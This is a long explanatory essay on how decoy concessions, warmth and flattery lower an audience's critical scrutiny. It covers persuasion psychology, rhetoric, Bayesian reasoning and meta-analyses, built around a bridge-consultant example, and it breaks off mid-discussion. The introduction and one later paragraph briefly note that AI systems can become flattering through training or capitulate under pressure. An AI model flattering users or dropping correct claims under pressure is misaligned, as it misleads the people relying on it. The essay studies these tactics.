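# Concessions, warmth and flattery in persuasion: how they lower an audience's guard, and what changes when the persuader is an AI system

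## What does it mean to lower an audience's guard?

Persuasion is the attempt to change what people believe, or how they evaluate something, by communicating with them. An audience can examine the reasons in a message, and it can also judge whether the speaker knows the subject and means well. Judging the speaker takes less effort, but it means that someone who seems honest or friendly may get people to accept a claim that the reasons alone would not have convinced them of. Persuaders have long taken advantage of this by admitting a small fault, being warm or praising the audience. Psychologists, linguists and scholars of rhetoric have studied these behaviors in people. Researchers now also study them in AI systems, which training can make warm and flattering even when nobody set out to make them persuasive.

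Suppose a consultant tells a town council to replace an old bridge instead of repairing it. "A repair costs two million and lasts ten years," he says. "A new bridge costs nine million and lasts sixty. That is 200,000 a year against 150,000, so replace it." His main claim is that the council should replace the bridge, and it depends heavily on the sixty-year figure. If the new bridge lasted only forty years, it would cost 225,000 a year, and the repair would be cheaper. The consultant copied the sixty-year figure from the builder's brochure and never checked it.

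Now he gives the same argument with a different opening: "I'll be straight with you. The new bridge will be uglier than the old one, and no drawing of mine will change that." He then gives the same costs and the same sixty years, and the bridge's looks play no part in his calculation. The opening is a decoy concession, an admission of a minor fault that a speaker chooses because it makes him look honest and does little to weaken his main claim.

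Or he begins: "It's a pleasure to work with councillors who read the reports this closely. I grew up in a town like this one, and I want you to get it right." Warmth is the show of friendliness and good intent. The praise is flattery if he gives it for its effect or if the councillors have not earned it. Speakers often combine the two, but they can be warm without praising anyone.

The evidence for the sixty-year figure is equally thin in all three speeches. An audience's critical guard is the checking it does, of both the argument and the speaker's motives, before it accepts a claim. If the council would have asked about the figure after the plain speech but doesn't ask after one of the others, the consultant has lowered its guard. His wording doesn't prove a trick, because an engineer who had verified the figure and simply thought the council should know about the looks could open with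 the same words. The consultant's admission is a decoy because he chose to admit the ugliness and kept quiet about the brochure.

### What the guard consists of

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) uses "elaboration" to mean the extent to which a person thinks through the arguments that bear on an issue. Elaboration ranges from no thought at all to full scrutiny of every argument, depending on the person's motivation (such as whether the issue affects them) and ability (such as whether they know enough and can concentrate). Towards the high end, people take the central route and judge the arguments on their merits, while towards the low end they take the peripheral route and rely on a simple cue, such as whether the speaker is an expert or attractive. Attitudes that people form by the central route last longer, predict behaviour better and stand up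 better to later attack.

The model also allows one feature of a message to serve as an argument, act as a cue, or change how much and how favourably people think about the arguments. The consultant's warmth might act as a cue (he is nice, so he is probably right), or it might make the councillors less inclined to look for holes. Concessions fit the model a little awkwardly, because a listener who notices that a speaker is arguing against his own interest, and trusts him for it, has done some reasoning. Petty and Cacioppo still counted this as the peripheral route, since none of the reasoning was about the merits of the arguments. A councillor can think hard about why the consultant mentioned the ugliness without ever thinking about the sixty years.

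The classic experiment on the two routes came from Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*. They played 145 undergraduates a taped speech in favour of making students pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Some students believed the change could come the next year, when it would affect them, and others believed it was ten years away. Some heard strong arguments with statistics, and others heard weak ones that relied on opinion and anecdote. The experimenters attributed the speech either to a high-school class or to a national commission led by a Princeton professor. Among students with something at stake, strong arguments persuaded more than weak ones, and the source made no significant difference. Among students with nothing at stake, the commission persuaded more than the high-school class, and the strength of the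 arguments made no significant difference. On a standardised scale with zero as the average attitude, students with nothing at stake who heard weak arguments averaged 0.25 when the speech was attributed to the commission and −0.64 when it was attributed to the high-school class. Students who might have to sit the exam averaged −0.38 and −0.58 after the same weak arguments.

The cue in that experiment was expertise, so the result does not show whether warmth or admissions work the same way, though Chaiken (1980) found a similar pattern for likable speakers. When Petty and colleagues asked students how qualified the author was, the commission's name raised the average rating from 5.7 to 6.8 on an 11-point scale, while strong arguments raised it from 4.9 to 7.6. Students were inferring source credibility, meaning how expert and trustworthy a speaker seems, from the quality of the arguments they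 heard. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) disputed the division into two routes, arguing that people treat both facts about the speaker and arguments about the issue as evidence. If that is right, a council that relies on a consultant's record is using different evidence, which may be good or bad, and is not necessarily thinking less.

Philosophers and cognitive scientists have studied the guard as part of how people decide what and whom to trust. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) proposed that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for managing the risk that others will misinform them. Some of these assess the content of a message, chiefly by checking whether it fits what the listener already believes, and others assess the source. A reliable informant must be competent, and also benevolent in the sense that she intends to share genuine information with this audience.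 Both vary with the occasion, so one may trust Joan about Japanese prints but trust her less when she has one to sell. Tracking competence and benevolence topic by topic takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression, which they form quickly. In an experiment that Sperber and colleagues cite, people who saw a face for a tenth of a second judged its trustworthiness much as people with unlimited time did (a correlation of 0.73). Warmth adds to the general impression of benevolence, but it is little evidence of whether the consultant is being candid with the council about bridges.

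Researchers disagree about whether people's guard is normally up or down. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues argued that people automatically accept what they hear and reject it, if at all, afterwards. They taught participants invented facts about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and distracted some of them while a signal marked the statement true or false. The distracted participants tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues objected that it makes no difference to anyone whether a statement about a Monishna is false. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov later used statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. Sperber and colleagues compare a listener to someone walking down a crowded street, who trusts the other pedestrians but keeps track of where they are going, mostly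 without noticing. On this view, vigilance is compatible with trust, though not with blind trust, and it rises when the surroundings call for it. A persuader would only need to keep it from rising when it should. Sperber and colleagues offered their account as a research programme and did not argue each part in detail, but it has the advantage of explaining how people could ever notice that a situation calls for suspicion.

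It also allows for an honest way past the guard. A speaker who expects doubt can give reasons that let the listener see for himself how the claim fits with his other beliefs. The consultant could hand over maintenance records from similar bridges. The council might then stop asking questions without having been tricked, because it would have checked the claim and found the support it was looking for.

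People's guard also depends on what they know about persuaders. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, complained that theories of persuasion had ignored what people know about persuaders' goals and tactics, and about how to cope with them. They called this persuasion knowledge. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe it as consumers' literacy in common marketing tactics and their assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve. A councillor who has bought a few used cars may recognize "I'll be straight with you" as a sales technique and discount it, but only if she thinks of this at the right moment. According to *Persuasion and attitude change*, a set of lecture notes, Campbell and Kirmani found in 2000 that people's inferences about a persuader's motive depend on how readily the motive comes to mind and how much mental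 capacity they have to spare. Someone following an annual-cost calculation has less capacity to spare. Persuasion knowledge can also lead the councillor to discount the phrase when the engineer says it sincerely.

### Conceding as a figure of speech and as a move in talk

Writers on rhetoric discussed this long before psychologists did. In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle named three means of persuasion that a speech can supply: the argument, the audience's emotions and the speaker's character. He thought character was almost the most powerful of the three. An audience trusts a speaker who shows good sense, virtue and goodwill, and Aristotle wanted the speech itself to produce that trust, whatever the speaker's reputation. A speaker can therefore compose a speech to give the appearance of good character, and a fair-minded admission or a kind word is an obvious thing to include.

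Rhetoricians call one such device epitrope. *Epitrope*, a reference entry from the French national research centre CNRS, uses the lexicographer Littré's definition, in which the speaker concedes something disputable to give his argument more authority. The entry suggests that this works because arguers normally refute whatever they can and concede the rest, so a listener who hears a concession infers that the speaker had no answer to the point. The admission looks forced, which makes it believable. In epitrope, however, the speaker could have contested the point, as the consultant could have contested whether the new bridge is ugly. If he concedes a doubtful point, he may look like a poor arguer, and if he concedes something plainly false, the audience hears irony.

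A companion entry, CNRS's *Concession*, separates negotiated concessions, in which an arguer lowers a demand or gives up a contested sub-point, from purely verbal ones. Its example of a verbal concession is a manager who says that social relations are extremely tense, but that the company still has to go on restructuring. He admits that an argument for the opposite conclusion exists and draws nothing from it. Yet a listener will tend to assume that he weighed the tension against the restructuring before he spoke, because "but" implies that he did. He may have, but the listener can't tell from the sentence alone.

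The social psychologists Charles Antaki and Margaret Wetherell have made the closest study of how this works in conversation. In *Show concessions* (1999), they identified a sequence in which a speaker makes a claim, makes a show of conceding, and then restates the claim, which strengthens the speaker's position. Antaki's *Show concession* (2023) gives a short example. A New Zealander claims that New Zealanders are not spoilt in the way that Americans are, then grants, "all right, there's always ... extremes, there are a few", and returns with "but basically the average New Zealander is unspoilt."

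The speaker raises the objection before anyone else can, and limits it to a few extremes. Antaki argues that admitting and trivialising an objection in advance weakens it. An opponent who then brings up spoilt New Zealanders seems to be repeating what the speaker has already conceded. (The critic Roland Barthes thought that small admissions could protect whole institutions in a similar way.) The speaker also changes the claim from one about New Zealanders to one about the average New Zealander, which is easier to defend, though a listener may well hear the two as the same claim. *Showtime!*, an essay on the 1999 article, reports that the restated claim need not match the original closely, but that if it strays too far or comes too late, the audience no longer connects the two and the move fails.

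Speakers can also use a concession to attack. Antaki and Wetherell describe "Trojan Horses", which put a caricature of the other side into the concession, "stings in the tail", which reverse what the speaker has just granted, and "cheapeners", which praise the other side in a way that devalues it. *Showtime!* finds a sting in the first presidential debate of 2008, when Barack Obama turned agreement with John McCain into an accusation. He called McCain "absolutely right that we need more responsibility" and then added that the country needs it "not just when there's a crisis".

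Lindström and Londen (2013), in *Concession and reassertion*, found a closely similar pattern in everyday and institutional conversations in Swedish, so it is not limited to ideological debate. In such studies of recorded talk, a "stronger" position is one that is harder to answer. Whether listeners believe the claim more is a separate question, which psychologists have tested using messages that mention points against their own conclusion (two-sided messages).

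### Conceding, confessing and acknowledging

People use "admit" and "concede" loosely, which obscures differences in what a speaker gives up. When the consultant grants that the new bridge will be uglier, he concedes a point that counts against replacement, and the council can ask how much it should count. If he granted that the sixty years might be forty, that concession could defeat his claim.

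When the consultant says, "My first report gave the wrong date for the last inspection, and that was my mistake," he is confessing a personal fault. The confession may make him seem more honest but less competent, and a reliable informant needs to be both. It affects the case for a new bridge only to the extent that the council is relying on his word or the date matters to the calculations. Researchers call it stealing thunder when a speaker discloses something damaging about himself before someone else can.

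A speaker who says "I can see why people love the old bridge, but we should replace it" is using acknowledgement, which means treating the other view as understandable without granting that any part of it is correct. In Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive* (2025), an account of research on how ordinary people change one another's opinions, the researcher Naunov says that the most effective arguments combine personal narratives with respectful acknowledgement of the listener's perspective, and that this lowers defensiveness. He does not separate the effect of the acknowledgement from that of the stories in this remark. A listener can also become less defensive without becoming less critical. A resident who feels that the consultant has understood her may stop defending the old bridge and start looking properly at the figures, including the sixty years.

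All of these differ from capitulation, in which the speaker abandons the position he was arguing for. Capitulation is also called "concession" in some studies of AI systems, but a system that drops its claim under pressure is doing nearly the opposite of what the New Zealander did. A sentence can also fit more than one category. "I was wrong about the sixty years" is both a confession of fault and a concession, and a council that hears it should redo the calculation before giving the speaker credit for candour.

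## When should an admitted error raise trust in the main claim?

If a councillor trusts the consultant more because he admitted that the new bridge will be ugly, she is inferring what kind of speaker he is. Whether her inference is justified depends on how often different kinds of speaker make that admission. Bayes' rule, the probability formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, makes this relationship exact.

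Suppose there are only two kinds of consultant. Honest ones check the case for a new bridge before recommending it, and tell the council about anything that undermines it. Strategic ones say whatever they think will get the recommendation accepted. The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the chance that the consultant is honest divided by the chance that he is strategic:

odds of honesty after the admission = odds of honesty before it × (chance that an honest speaker makes it ÷ chance that a strategic speaker makes it)

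The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The admission is evidence of honesty only if this ratio is above one, meaning honest speakers make it more often than strategic ones. Even a rare admission can be evidence of honesty. If 5% of honest speakers and 1% of strategic ones make it, hearing it multiplies the odds of honesty by five. An admission that nearly everyone makes hardly changes the odds, because the ratio is close to one.

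### A worked example

Suppose the council first thinks the consultant is as likely to be honest as strategic, so the odds that he is honest are 1 to 1. Suppose also that honest consultants' recommendations are right 90% of the time and strategic consultants' 50% of the time. Before he admits anything, the chance that he is right about the bridge is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.70.

Suppose that 60% of honest consultants would mention the ugliness (the rest forget or think it too obvious) and that 30% of strategic ones would. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the admission raises the odds that the consultant is honest from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 0.67. The probability that the recommendation is right becomes 0.67 × 0.9 + 0.33 × 0.5, or 0.77. The table shows what happens if strategic consultants make the admission more often, and what the council should think of a consultant who doesn't make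 it.

| Strategic consultants who admit the flaw | Honesty after the admission | Claim after the admission | Honesty after silence | Claim after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

In the bottom row, the admission has become a stock sales line, and the council should trust a consultant slightly less for using it.

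The table also shows why a free admission tends to lose its value. When only 30% of strategic consultants admit the flaw, the council's confidence in the recommendation is 0.77 after an admission and 0.65 after silence, so more of them will start to admit it. The advantage disappears at 60%, and beyond that silence is more convincing, which gives them a reason to stop. This assumes that the council knows how often each kind of consultant makes the admission, which real audiences rarely do. A council that thinks the top row applies when the bottom one does will put its confidence in the recommendation at 0.77 when it should be 0.67.

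Even a genuine sign of honesty can raise confidence in the claim by only a limited amount. Here, each 10-point rise in the probability that the consultant is honest adds 4 points to the probability that his recommendation is right, because honest consultants are right 40 percentage points more often than the other kind. Even if the council became certain that he was honest, it should give his recommendation only a 90% chance of being right. If honest consultants copied figures from brochures too, and were right only 60% of the time, the same admission would raise that chance from 55% to 57%. The result also depends on how likely the council thought he was to be honest before the admission. A council that gave him only a 10% chance of being honest should raise that to 18%.

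### When the flaw counts against the claim

Admitting the ugliness affects the claim mainly through what it shows about the consultant's honesty, but many flaws also count against the claim directly. Suppose he admits that the ground under one of the piers is soft, and that soft ground is twice as common where building a new bridge is a mistake as where it is a good idea. The council should then halve the odds that he is right. His candour had raised them to about 3.3, so they fall to about 1.6, a chance of 0.62. The council has some reason to think him more honest than before, but it should be less confident in his recommendation than the 0.70 it started with. With these numbers, an admission raises belief in the claim on balance only if the flaw is less than about 1.4 times as common among bad recommendations as among good ones. An admission that the bridge might last only forty years would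 far exceed that limit, because at forty years the repair is cheaper.

Admitting a mistake, such as the wrong inspection date, can also make the speaker seem less competent. If the admission led the council to lower its estimate of how often he is right when he is honest from 0.9 to 0.75, the probability that his recommendation is right would be 0.67, slightly lower than before the admission. This would happen even with the probability that he is honest at 0.67. How much a wrong date should lower the council's estimate depends on whether careful people make that kind of mistake.

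### Cheap and costly admissions

Strategic speakers are less likely to copy an admission if making it leaves them worse off. Economists call communication "cheap talk" when the choice of message affects the sender only through the receiver's response. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows more than the receiver and may have different interests. The receiver acts on the message, and that action affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. If the consultant always wanted the council to believe in a somewhat longer life than the true one, the council could not take "fifty-three years" at face value, but it might still learn something from "decades rather than years". Cheap talk can therefore inform people, but it becomes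 vaguer as the two sides' interests differ more.

The economist Navin Kartik added a penalty for lying to this model in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. The penalty is lowest for telling the truth, each further step away from the truth adds more to it than the last, and a number k sets its weight. With k at zero, this is Sobel and Crawford's model of cheap talk, but any k above zero makes the message a costly signal. The same consultant could face a high k for one sentence and a low one for another. He might lose his licence for a false figure in a signed report, but nobody will punish him for what he says about the bridge's looks.

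A speaker can also give something up by making an admission. Suppose the consultant says, "Your own engineers could supervise the construction, so you don't need to pay my firm for that." He loses a fee, but the case for the bridge is no weaker. If 40% of honest consultants and 5% of strategic ones would say this, the likelihood ratio is eight. The probability that he is honest rises to 0.89 and the probability that his claim is true rises to 0.86, much larger increases than from admitting the ugliness. The lost fee raises trust only because it discourages strategic consultants more than honest ones. If both kinds were equally reluctant to lose it, the admission would be rarer but no better as evidence.

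Most admissions that hurt a speaker do so by damaging his main claim. A consultant who says that he took the sixty-year figure from the builder's brochure and never checked it has given the council good evidence of his honesty, but he has also taken away its main reason for building the bridge. A decoy concession is attractive because it leaves the claim almost untouched, but almost any strategic speaker can make one for the same reason, so it is weak evidence of honesty. A speaker also loses little by admitting a fault that was about to come out anyway, as is often the case in stealing thunder.

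The council should also compare the cost with what the consultant stands to gain. Giving up a 20,000 supervision fee is a real sacrifice if he earns 30,000 from the rest of the job, but a modest investment if a decision to build a new bridge would bring him 500,000 from the builder.

### Telling the truth until it pays to lie

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied this kind of investment over time. In his models, a listener must decide whether to trust an adviser who may be a friend, who wants what she wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The adviser can show that he is reliable only by how he acts. The listener finds out afterwards whether each piece of advice was accurate, and some decisions matter more than others. An enemy who lies at the first opportunity gains what is at stake then but loses her trust. He may do better by giving accurate and useful advice while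 little is at stake, so that she believes him when he lies about something more important.

Suppose the consultant has already advised the council on street lighting, a drain and a car park, and was right each time. If honest consultants get such matters right 95% of the time and strategic ones 75%, because strategic ones sometimes cheat even on small matters, each correct report multiplies the odds of honesty by about 1.27. Three correct reports roughly double the odds, as much as the admission about the ugliness did in the top row of the table. But a strategic consultant who knows that the council will soon be choosing a bridge has good reason to be honest about the drain. If he also gets small matters right 95% of the time, his record is no evidence about his motives, though it may still show that he is competent.

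The same reasoning gives the council grounds to trust the consultant. Sobel's theory also explains how long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts, since an adviser who hopes to be hired again has something to lose. If the consultant expects 400,000 from future work for the council and would gain 100,000 by misleading it about the bridge, he does better to tell the truth, whatever his motives. The council can't rely on this if he is about to retire, if the bridge is worth more to him than all the later work, or if nobody will find out for forty years whether the figure of sixty was right.

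A decoy concession is a little like this whole history compressed into one speech. The consultant says something true and slightly unwelcome about the bridge's looks, which the councillors can confirm from the drawings, and a minute later he asks them to believe his claim about the sixty years. Because he already wanted their trust for that claim when he mentioned the looks, his accuracy about the looks is weak evidence that the claim is accurate.

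### What does it mean if the only faults are trivial?

The consultant mentioned the ugliness and nothing worse, which a councillor might also take as a sign that there is nothing worse. Harris, Corner and Hahn worked out when such arguments from silence are sound in *Damned by Faint Praise* (2009). Their main example is a reference letter for a would-be mathematics student that says only that he is punctual and polite. Both are good qualities, but the letter makes readers think less of him. Harris and colleagues explain this, both there and in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (2013), as a reasonable inference from what the letter omits.

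A source can say that something is so, say that it isn't, or say nothing either way. In a reference letter, silence about a student's ability counts against the student if a referee would be less likely to stay silent about an able student than about a weak one. How strongly it counts depends on how complete readers expect the information to be. A railway timetable is supposed to list every stop, so if Oxford isn't on it, the train doesn't stop there. A maths teacher who wants to help a student would normally mention that he is good at maths, but a tutor who sees him once a term might not know, so the tutor's silence is weaker evidence.

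To test this, Harris and colleagues gave 95 Cardiff undergraduates an invented university application from James Driver and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 whether he should be accepted to study mathematics. The students then read that James was "punctual, and always did his best to look smart". Their ratings fell significantly when this was all his maths teacher said, but did not change reliably when the remark came from his tutor. The same remark raised ratings further when the teacher had first described James as clever and able to criticise proofs. The researchers also asked students how likely the referee was to mention James's mathematical ability if he had it and if he didn't. Of the 62 students who had read only the weak remark and answered these questions, all but four gave answers implying that silence about his ability was a bad sign, and none of those four lowered their ratings.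 These answers are a weaker test than the ratings, because almost everyone in the tutor's group must also have thought his silence a bad sign, although under the theory it should have been roughly neutral. Predictions calculated from individual students' answers correlated with their ratings at 0.43, a moderate fit.

When a speaker admits only trivial faults, his silence about serious ones should reassure the audience to the extent that it thinks he would have mentioned them. Suppose the council thinks there is a 30% chance of a serious fault in the plan. An honest consultant who had looked properly would mention such a fault nine times in ten, so his silence should lower the chance to about 4%. A strategic consultant would never mention it, so the chance should stay at 30%. If the council thinks the two kinds of consultant are equally likely, it should put the chance at about 19%. If the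 admission about looks has made it 67% confident that he is honest, it should put the chance at about 15%. A decoy concession can therefore help the consultant both by making him seem honest and by making his silence about other faults more reassuring.

Admitting a drawback also makes the consultant's account look complete. A speaker who says "there is one drawback" sounds as if he has listed them all, while one who mentions none plainly hasn't. The councillor may then assume that there are no other drawbacks, even though the consultant had a reason to leave some out. In the letter about James, the referee's silence was more informative because he wanted to help and would have included any good news he had. The consultant's silence is less informative because he wants to sell the bridge and would have left out bad news anyway.

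Sincerity isn't enough here either. The consultant never checked the sixty-year figure for the bridge's lifespan, so he might honestly say that he knows of no serious fault. He would then be in the tutor's position, and his silence about the figure would be no evidence that it was sound.

### How people judge speakers who argue against type

A speaker who argues against his own interest gives an audience much better evidence than one who admits a minor fault, and several experiments have tested whether people respond to that evidence. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Walster, Aronson and Abrahams had people read an interview with a habitual criminal, Joe "The Shoulder" Napolitano. In one version he argued for more lenient courts, and in another for stricter ones. Other people read the same arguments attributed to a respected public official. When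 the criminal argued for leniency, opinion moved slightly away from his position. When he argued for stricter courts, he was about as persuasive as the official.

The readers' reaction makes sense by Bayes' rule. Criminals acting in their own interest seldom call for stricter courts, so one who does has probably been moved by something else, such as the evidence. This inference depends on the readers being right about his interests, and he might have been hoping to impress a parole board. The result also can't simply be applied to decoy concessions, because the criminal's whole conclusion went against his interest, while the consultant's conclusion suits him and only one of his remarks does not.

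Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978), in *Causal Inferences about Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*, examined two reasons an audience might doubt a speaker. He might have a one-sided view of the facts (knowledge bias), or he might be unwilling to say what he really thinks (reporting bias). Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, describes the experiment. Participants read about a small town whose main employer was polluting a river. Major changes to its waste disposal could put the company in financial trouble, while gradual ones might ruin the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a campaign speech in favour of the river. Some participants learned that he had past ties to environmental interests, and others that he had past ties to industrial ones. The researchers also varied whether he was addressing company workers, or environmentalists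 and businesspeople who depended on tourism.

The lawyer was more persuasive when he took a position that participants didn't expect. If he had an environmental background, they thought he was sincere but biased. If he was telling environmentalists what they wanted to hear, they thought he was insincere. In the bridge example, a knowledge bias would lower the 0.9 chance that an honest consultant is right, while a reporting bias would lower the chance that he is honest. Admitting that the bridge is ugly can help with reporting bias but does very little about knowledge bias. A consultant who has spent his career building bridges may be candid about their looks and still overestimate how long they last.

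Wood lists nine earlier studies, including the one with the criminal, in which speakers who went against expectations generally seemed more honest or impartial and persuaded more. She also mentions studies that did not find the expected effect. In her own follow-up, 288 female undergraduates read two interviews with a student called Jim H. In the first he strongly supported or opposed unlimited freedom of speech, and a control group learned nothing about his background. In the second he argued for or against restricting pornography on campus, always taking the side opposite to the reader's. When his position didn't fit his background, readers thought him less biased and more objective, and attributed his view more to the factual evidence. They thought him equally sincere either way. Wood reports in her results section that opinions changed more when Jim's position fitted his background, but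 in her discussion she reports the reverse and describes it as a replication of the earlier experiment. One of these must be a mistake, and since the overall effect was only marginally significant, the study is poor evidence about persuasion in either direction.

The students also wrote down the arguments they remembered. Those who read Jim arguing against what his background suggested recalled fewer arguments than the control group, and among them, students who thought he was less biased recalled fewer. Wood suggests that once they had decided he was unbiased, they felt less need to pay attention to what he said. Eagly and Chaiken had found the opposite in 1975, when people remembered more from speakers who went against expectations. But their topics were venereal disease and the job market for graduates, which probably mattered more to students than campus rules on pornography. If that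 explains the difference, a councillor who will have to answer for the nine million may listen more closely to a consultant who seems to be arguing against his own side, while a resident with little at stake may decide that the consultant is fair and stop following the figures.

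## Do messages that admit a weakness persuade better?

In the spring of 1945, US Army planners feared that their soldiers expected Japan to collapse soon after Germany did. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield, three psychologists on the Army's research staff, used the problem to test two-sided messages (*Experiments on Mass Communication*, 1949). They played soldiers one of two versions of a recorded radio talk arguing that the war with Japan would last at least two years after Germany's surrender. One version gave only reasons to expect a long war, such as the distances in the Pacific and the size of the Japanese army. The other also gave several reasons to expect a shorter one, such as American naval victories and the chance to concentrate on a single enemy. A control group heard neither.

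Overall, the two versions worked equally well. Each raised the share of soldiers who expected more than a year and a half of further war from under 40% to 59%, while the control group barely changed. But which version worked better depended on what a soldier already believed. Among those who had expected a short war, the two-sided version moved a net 48% towards a longer estimate, compared with 36% for the one-sided version. Among those who had already expected a long war, the two-sided version moved 23% and the one-sided version 52%. The two-sided version also worked better on soldiers who had finished high school, and the one-sided version worked better on the rest.

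Neither version mentioned that Russia might join the war against Japan. Fewer of the soldiers who heard the two-sided talk thought that it had covered the facts well, and Hovland and colleagues put this down to the missing Russians, whose absence was easier to notice in a talk that seemed to weigh everything. A decoy concession carries the same risk, because a listener who already knows of a bigger problem will wonder why the speaker left it out. (Japan surrendered about three months after Germany, so both versions had moved the soldiers further from the truth.)

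The experiment suggested that speakers should mention the other side's points to educated or sceptical audiences and leave them out for audiences who already agree. Later research didn't support this rule. In *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (1999), the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe combined the results of 107 studies, conducted over five decades with 20,111 participants. According to a summary by the psychologist Jeremy Dean, *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*, O'Keefe found no evidence that one-sided messages work better on people who already agree or who have less education. How the speaker handled an objection after raising it mattered more.

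### Answering an objection or leaving it standing

Suppose the consultant tells the council that the town will lose its river crossing for eighteen months while the builders replace the bridge. His message is nonrefutational if he stops there, and refutational if he adds that a temporary bridge will carry the traffic and that the nine million already covers its cost.

Allen (1991), in *Meta-Analysis Comparing the Persuasiveness of One-Sided and Two-Sided Messages*, found that earlier researchers had used the same name for both kinds. In his meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies), refutational messages persuaded more than one-sided ones, and one-sided messages persuaded more than nonrefutational ones. Allen was testing two predictions. The first, derived from the Elaboration Likelihood Model, was that the better kind of message would depend on whether the audience already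 favoured the conclusion, as it had in the Army's experiment. The second came from the discounting hypothesis, which holds that listeners who hear only one side suspect the speaker of holding something back and give the arguments less weight. According to this hypothesis, a speaker can avoid the discount by raising the other side.

Allen concluded that the results were inconsistent with the first prediction and consistent with the discounting hypothesis. But the hypothesis alone doesn't explain why speakers who mention an objection without answering it persuade less than speakers who never mention it. A consultant who mentions the eighteen months and moves on has been as open about them as one who answers the point, so he should avoid the discount too. The hypothesis needs the further assumption that an unanswered objection usually does more damage than the suspicion it removes would have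 done.

The differences are small. O'Keefe (2002), in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, reports the averages from his 1999 review as correlations, where zero means the choice of message made no difference. Refutational messages did better than one-sided ones by 0.08 across 42 studies, and nonrefutational messages did worse than one-sided ones by 0.05 across 65. If half of all listeners agree with the speaker overall, a difference of 0.08 means that 54% agree after the refutational message and 46% after the one-sided one. A difference of 0.05 means that 47.5% agree after the nonrefutational message and 52.5% after the one-sided one. The two averages nearly cancel out, so the claim in Dean's title is true of refutational messages but not of two-sided messages in general.

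Refutational messages persuade better, but they also concede the least. A consultant who says "you may worry about losing the crossing, but you won't lose it" has conceded nothing. He has also given the council another reason to agree with him, which is that the temporary bridge solves a problem they might have held against the plan. Some of the 0.08 gain may therefore come from the added argument rather than from candour. Nonrefutational messages are a better test of whether admitting a weakness helps, and on average they persuade slightly less than messages that don't mention the weakness. They are still an imperfect test of decoy concessions, since an experimenter may have the speaker mention a serious objection where a strategic speaker would have picked a trivial one.

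O'Keefe wanted to know whether people who argue responsibly are less persuasive. He found these results encouraging, because a responsible arguer should answer objections, and answering them tends to help. He considered mentioning an objection without answering it closer to evading that duty. This seems right for objections that have an answer, but some don't. If there is no money for a temporary bridge, the town will lose its crossing, and an honest consultant can only say so. O'Keefe's average suggests that the consultant will convince slightly fewer councillors than a rival who doesn't mention the loss.

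### Trusting the speaker without accepting the claim

O'Keefe's 1999 review also covered credibility, which admissions are supposed to raise. Outside advertising, speakers who raised objections and answered them were more credible and more persuasive than speakers who gave only one side, while those who left objections unanswered were less persuasive. Advertisements that admitted a drawback without answering it seemed more credible but were not reliably more persuasive. Since the 65 nonrefutational studies included these advertisements, the average loss in persuasion outside advertising was presumably somewhat larger than 0.05.

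Dean suggests that admitting a drawback does little to make advertising more persuasive because people know they are looking at an ad and ignore its attempts at balance. But if they ignored the admission, it should not have raised credibility either. It seems more likely that they gave the advertiser some credit for the admission but also counted the drawback against the product. An admission can therefore increase trust in the advertiser without making the main claim more persuasive.

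Martin Eisend's *Two-Sided Advertising: A Meta-Analysis* (2006), which covered only advertisements, reached a more favourable result. Like the other review, it found that two-sided advertisements make the source more credible. It also found that people thought these advertisements more novel, had fewer negative thoughts about them, liked the brand more and were more inclined to buy, so the two reviews disagree about whether the added credibility leads to persuasion.

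The disagreement is hard to settle by comparing the reviews' averages. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, left Eisend's review out of their survey of meta-analyses because it sometimes counted several results from the same participants. If a study asks the same hundred people two questions about a brand and a review counts the answers as separate results, the evidence looks more plentiful than it is, and that study gets extra weight. This is a reason to be less sure of Eisend's averages, though it doesn't show that he was wrong about buying intentions. The reviews' choice of outcomes probably doesn't explain the difference, since O'Keefe found in other work that average effects are similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

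Results may vary partly because some admitted drawbacks matter more to buyers than others. Crowley and Hoyer argued in 1994 that an advertiser most needs to refute a drawback when it concerns something buyers care about. A phone company could admit that its phone comes in only two colours and lose almost nothing, but if it admitted that the battery fails after a year, it would need to answer that objection. The average effect across many advertisements therefore depends on which flaws the advertisers admitted.

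Political and moral messages show a similar gap between being willing to listen and being convinced. Xu and Petty (2024), in *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for a Variety of Deeply Entrenched Attitudes*, ran three studies with 963 participants. They found that two-sided messages, which in this research acknowledge something on the reader's side before or after arguing against it, could make people with strong attitudes more open to the opposing position. The researchers plausibly treat openness as a step towards changing one's mind, but the benefit appeared in how open people said they felt, not in their attitudes on the issue.

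### When the admission is about the evidence

Speakers who want to be honest about scientific evidence often have to mention studies that contradict their conclusion. In *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages*, Liekefett and Becker (2026) tested how this affects an audience. They recruited 1,124 people in Germany for three experiments. All participants in the main analyses believed that homeopathy works better than a placebo. Those in the two-sided conditions read one text about individual studies that favoured homeopathy and another explaining that the evidence as a whole shows it works no better than a placebo. The order of the texts varied. In the first two experiments, participants also rated the trustworthiness of scientific research on homeopathy after each text.

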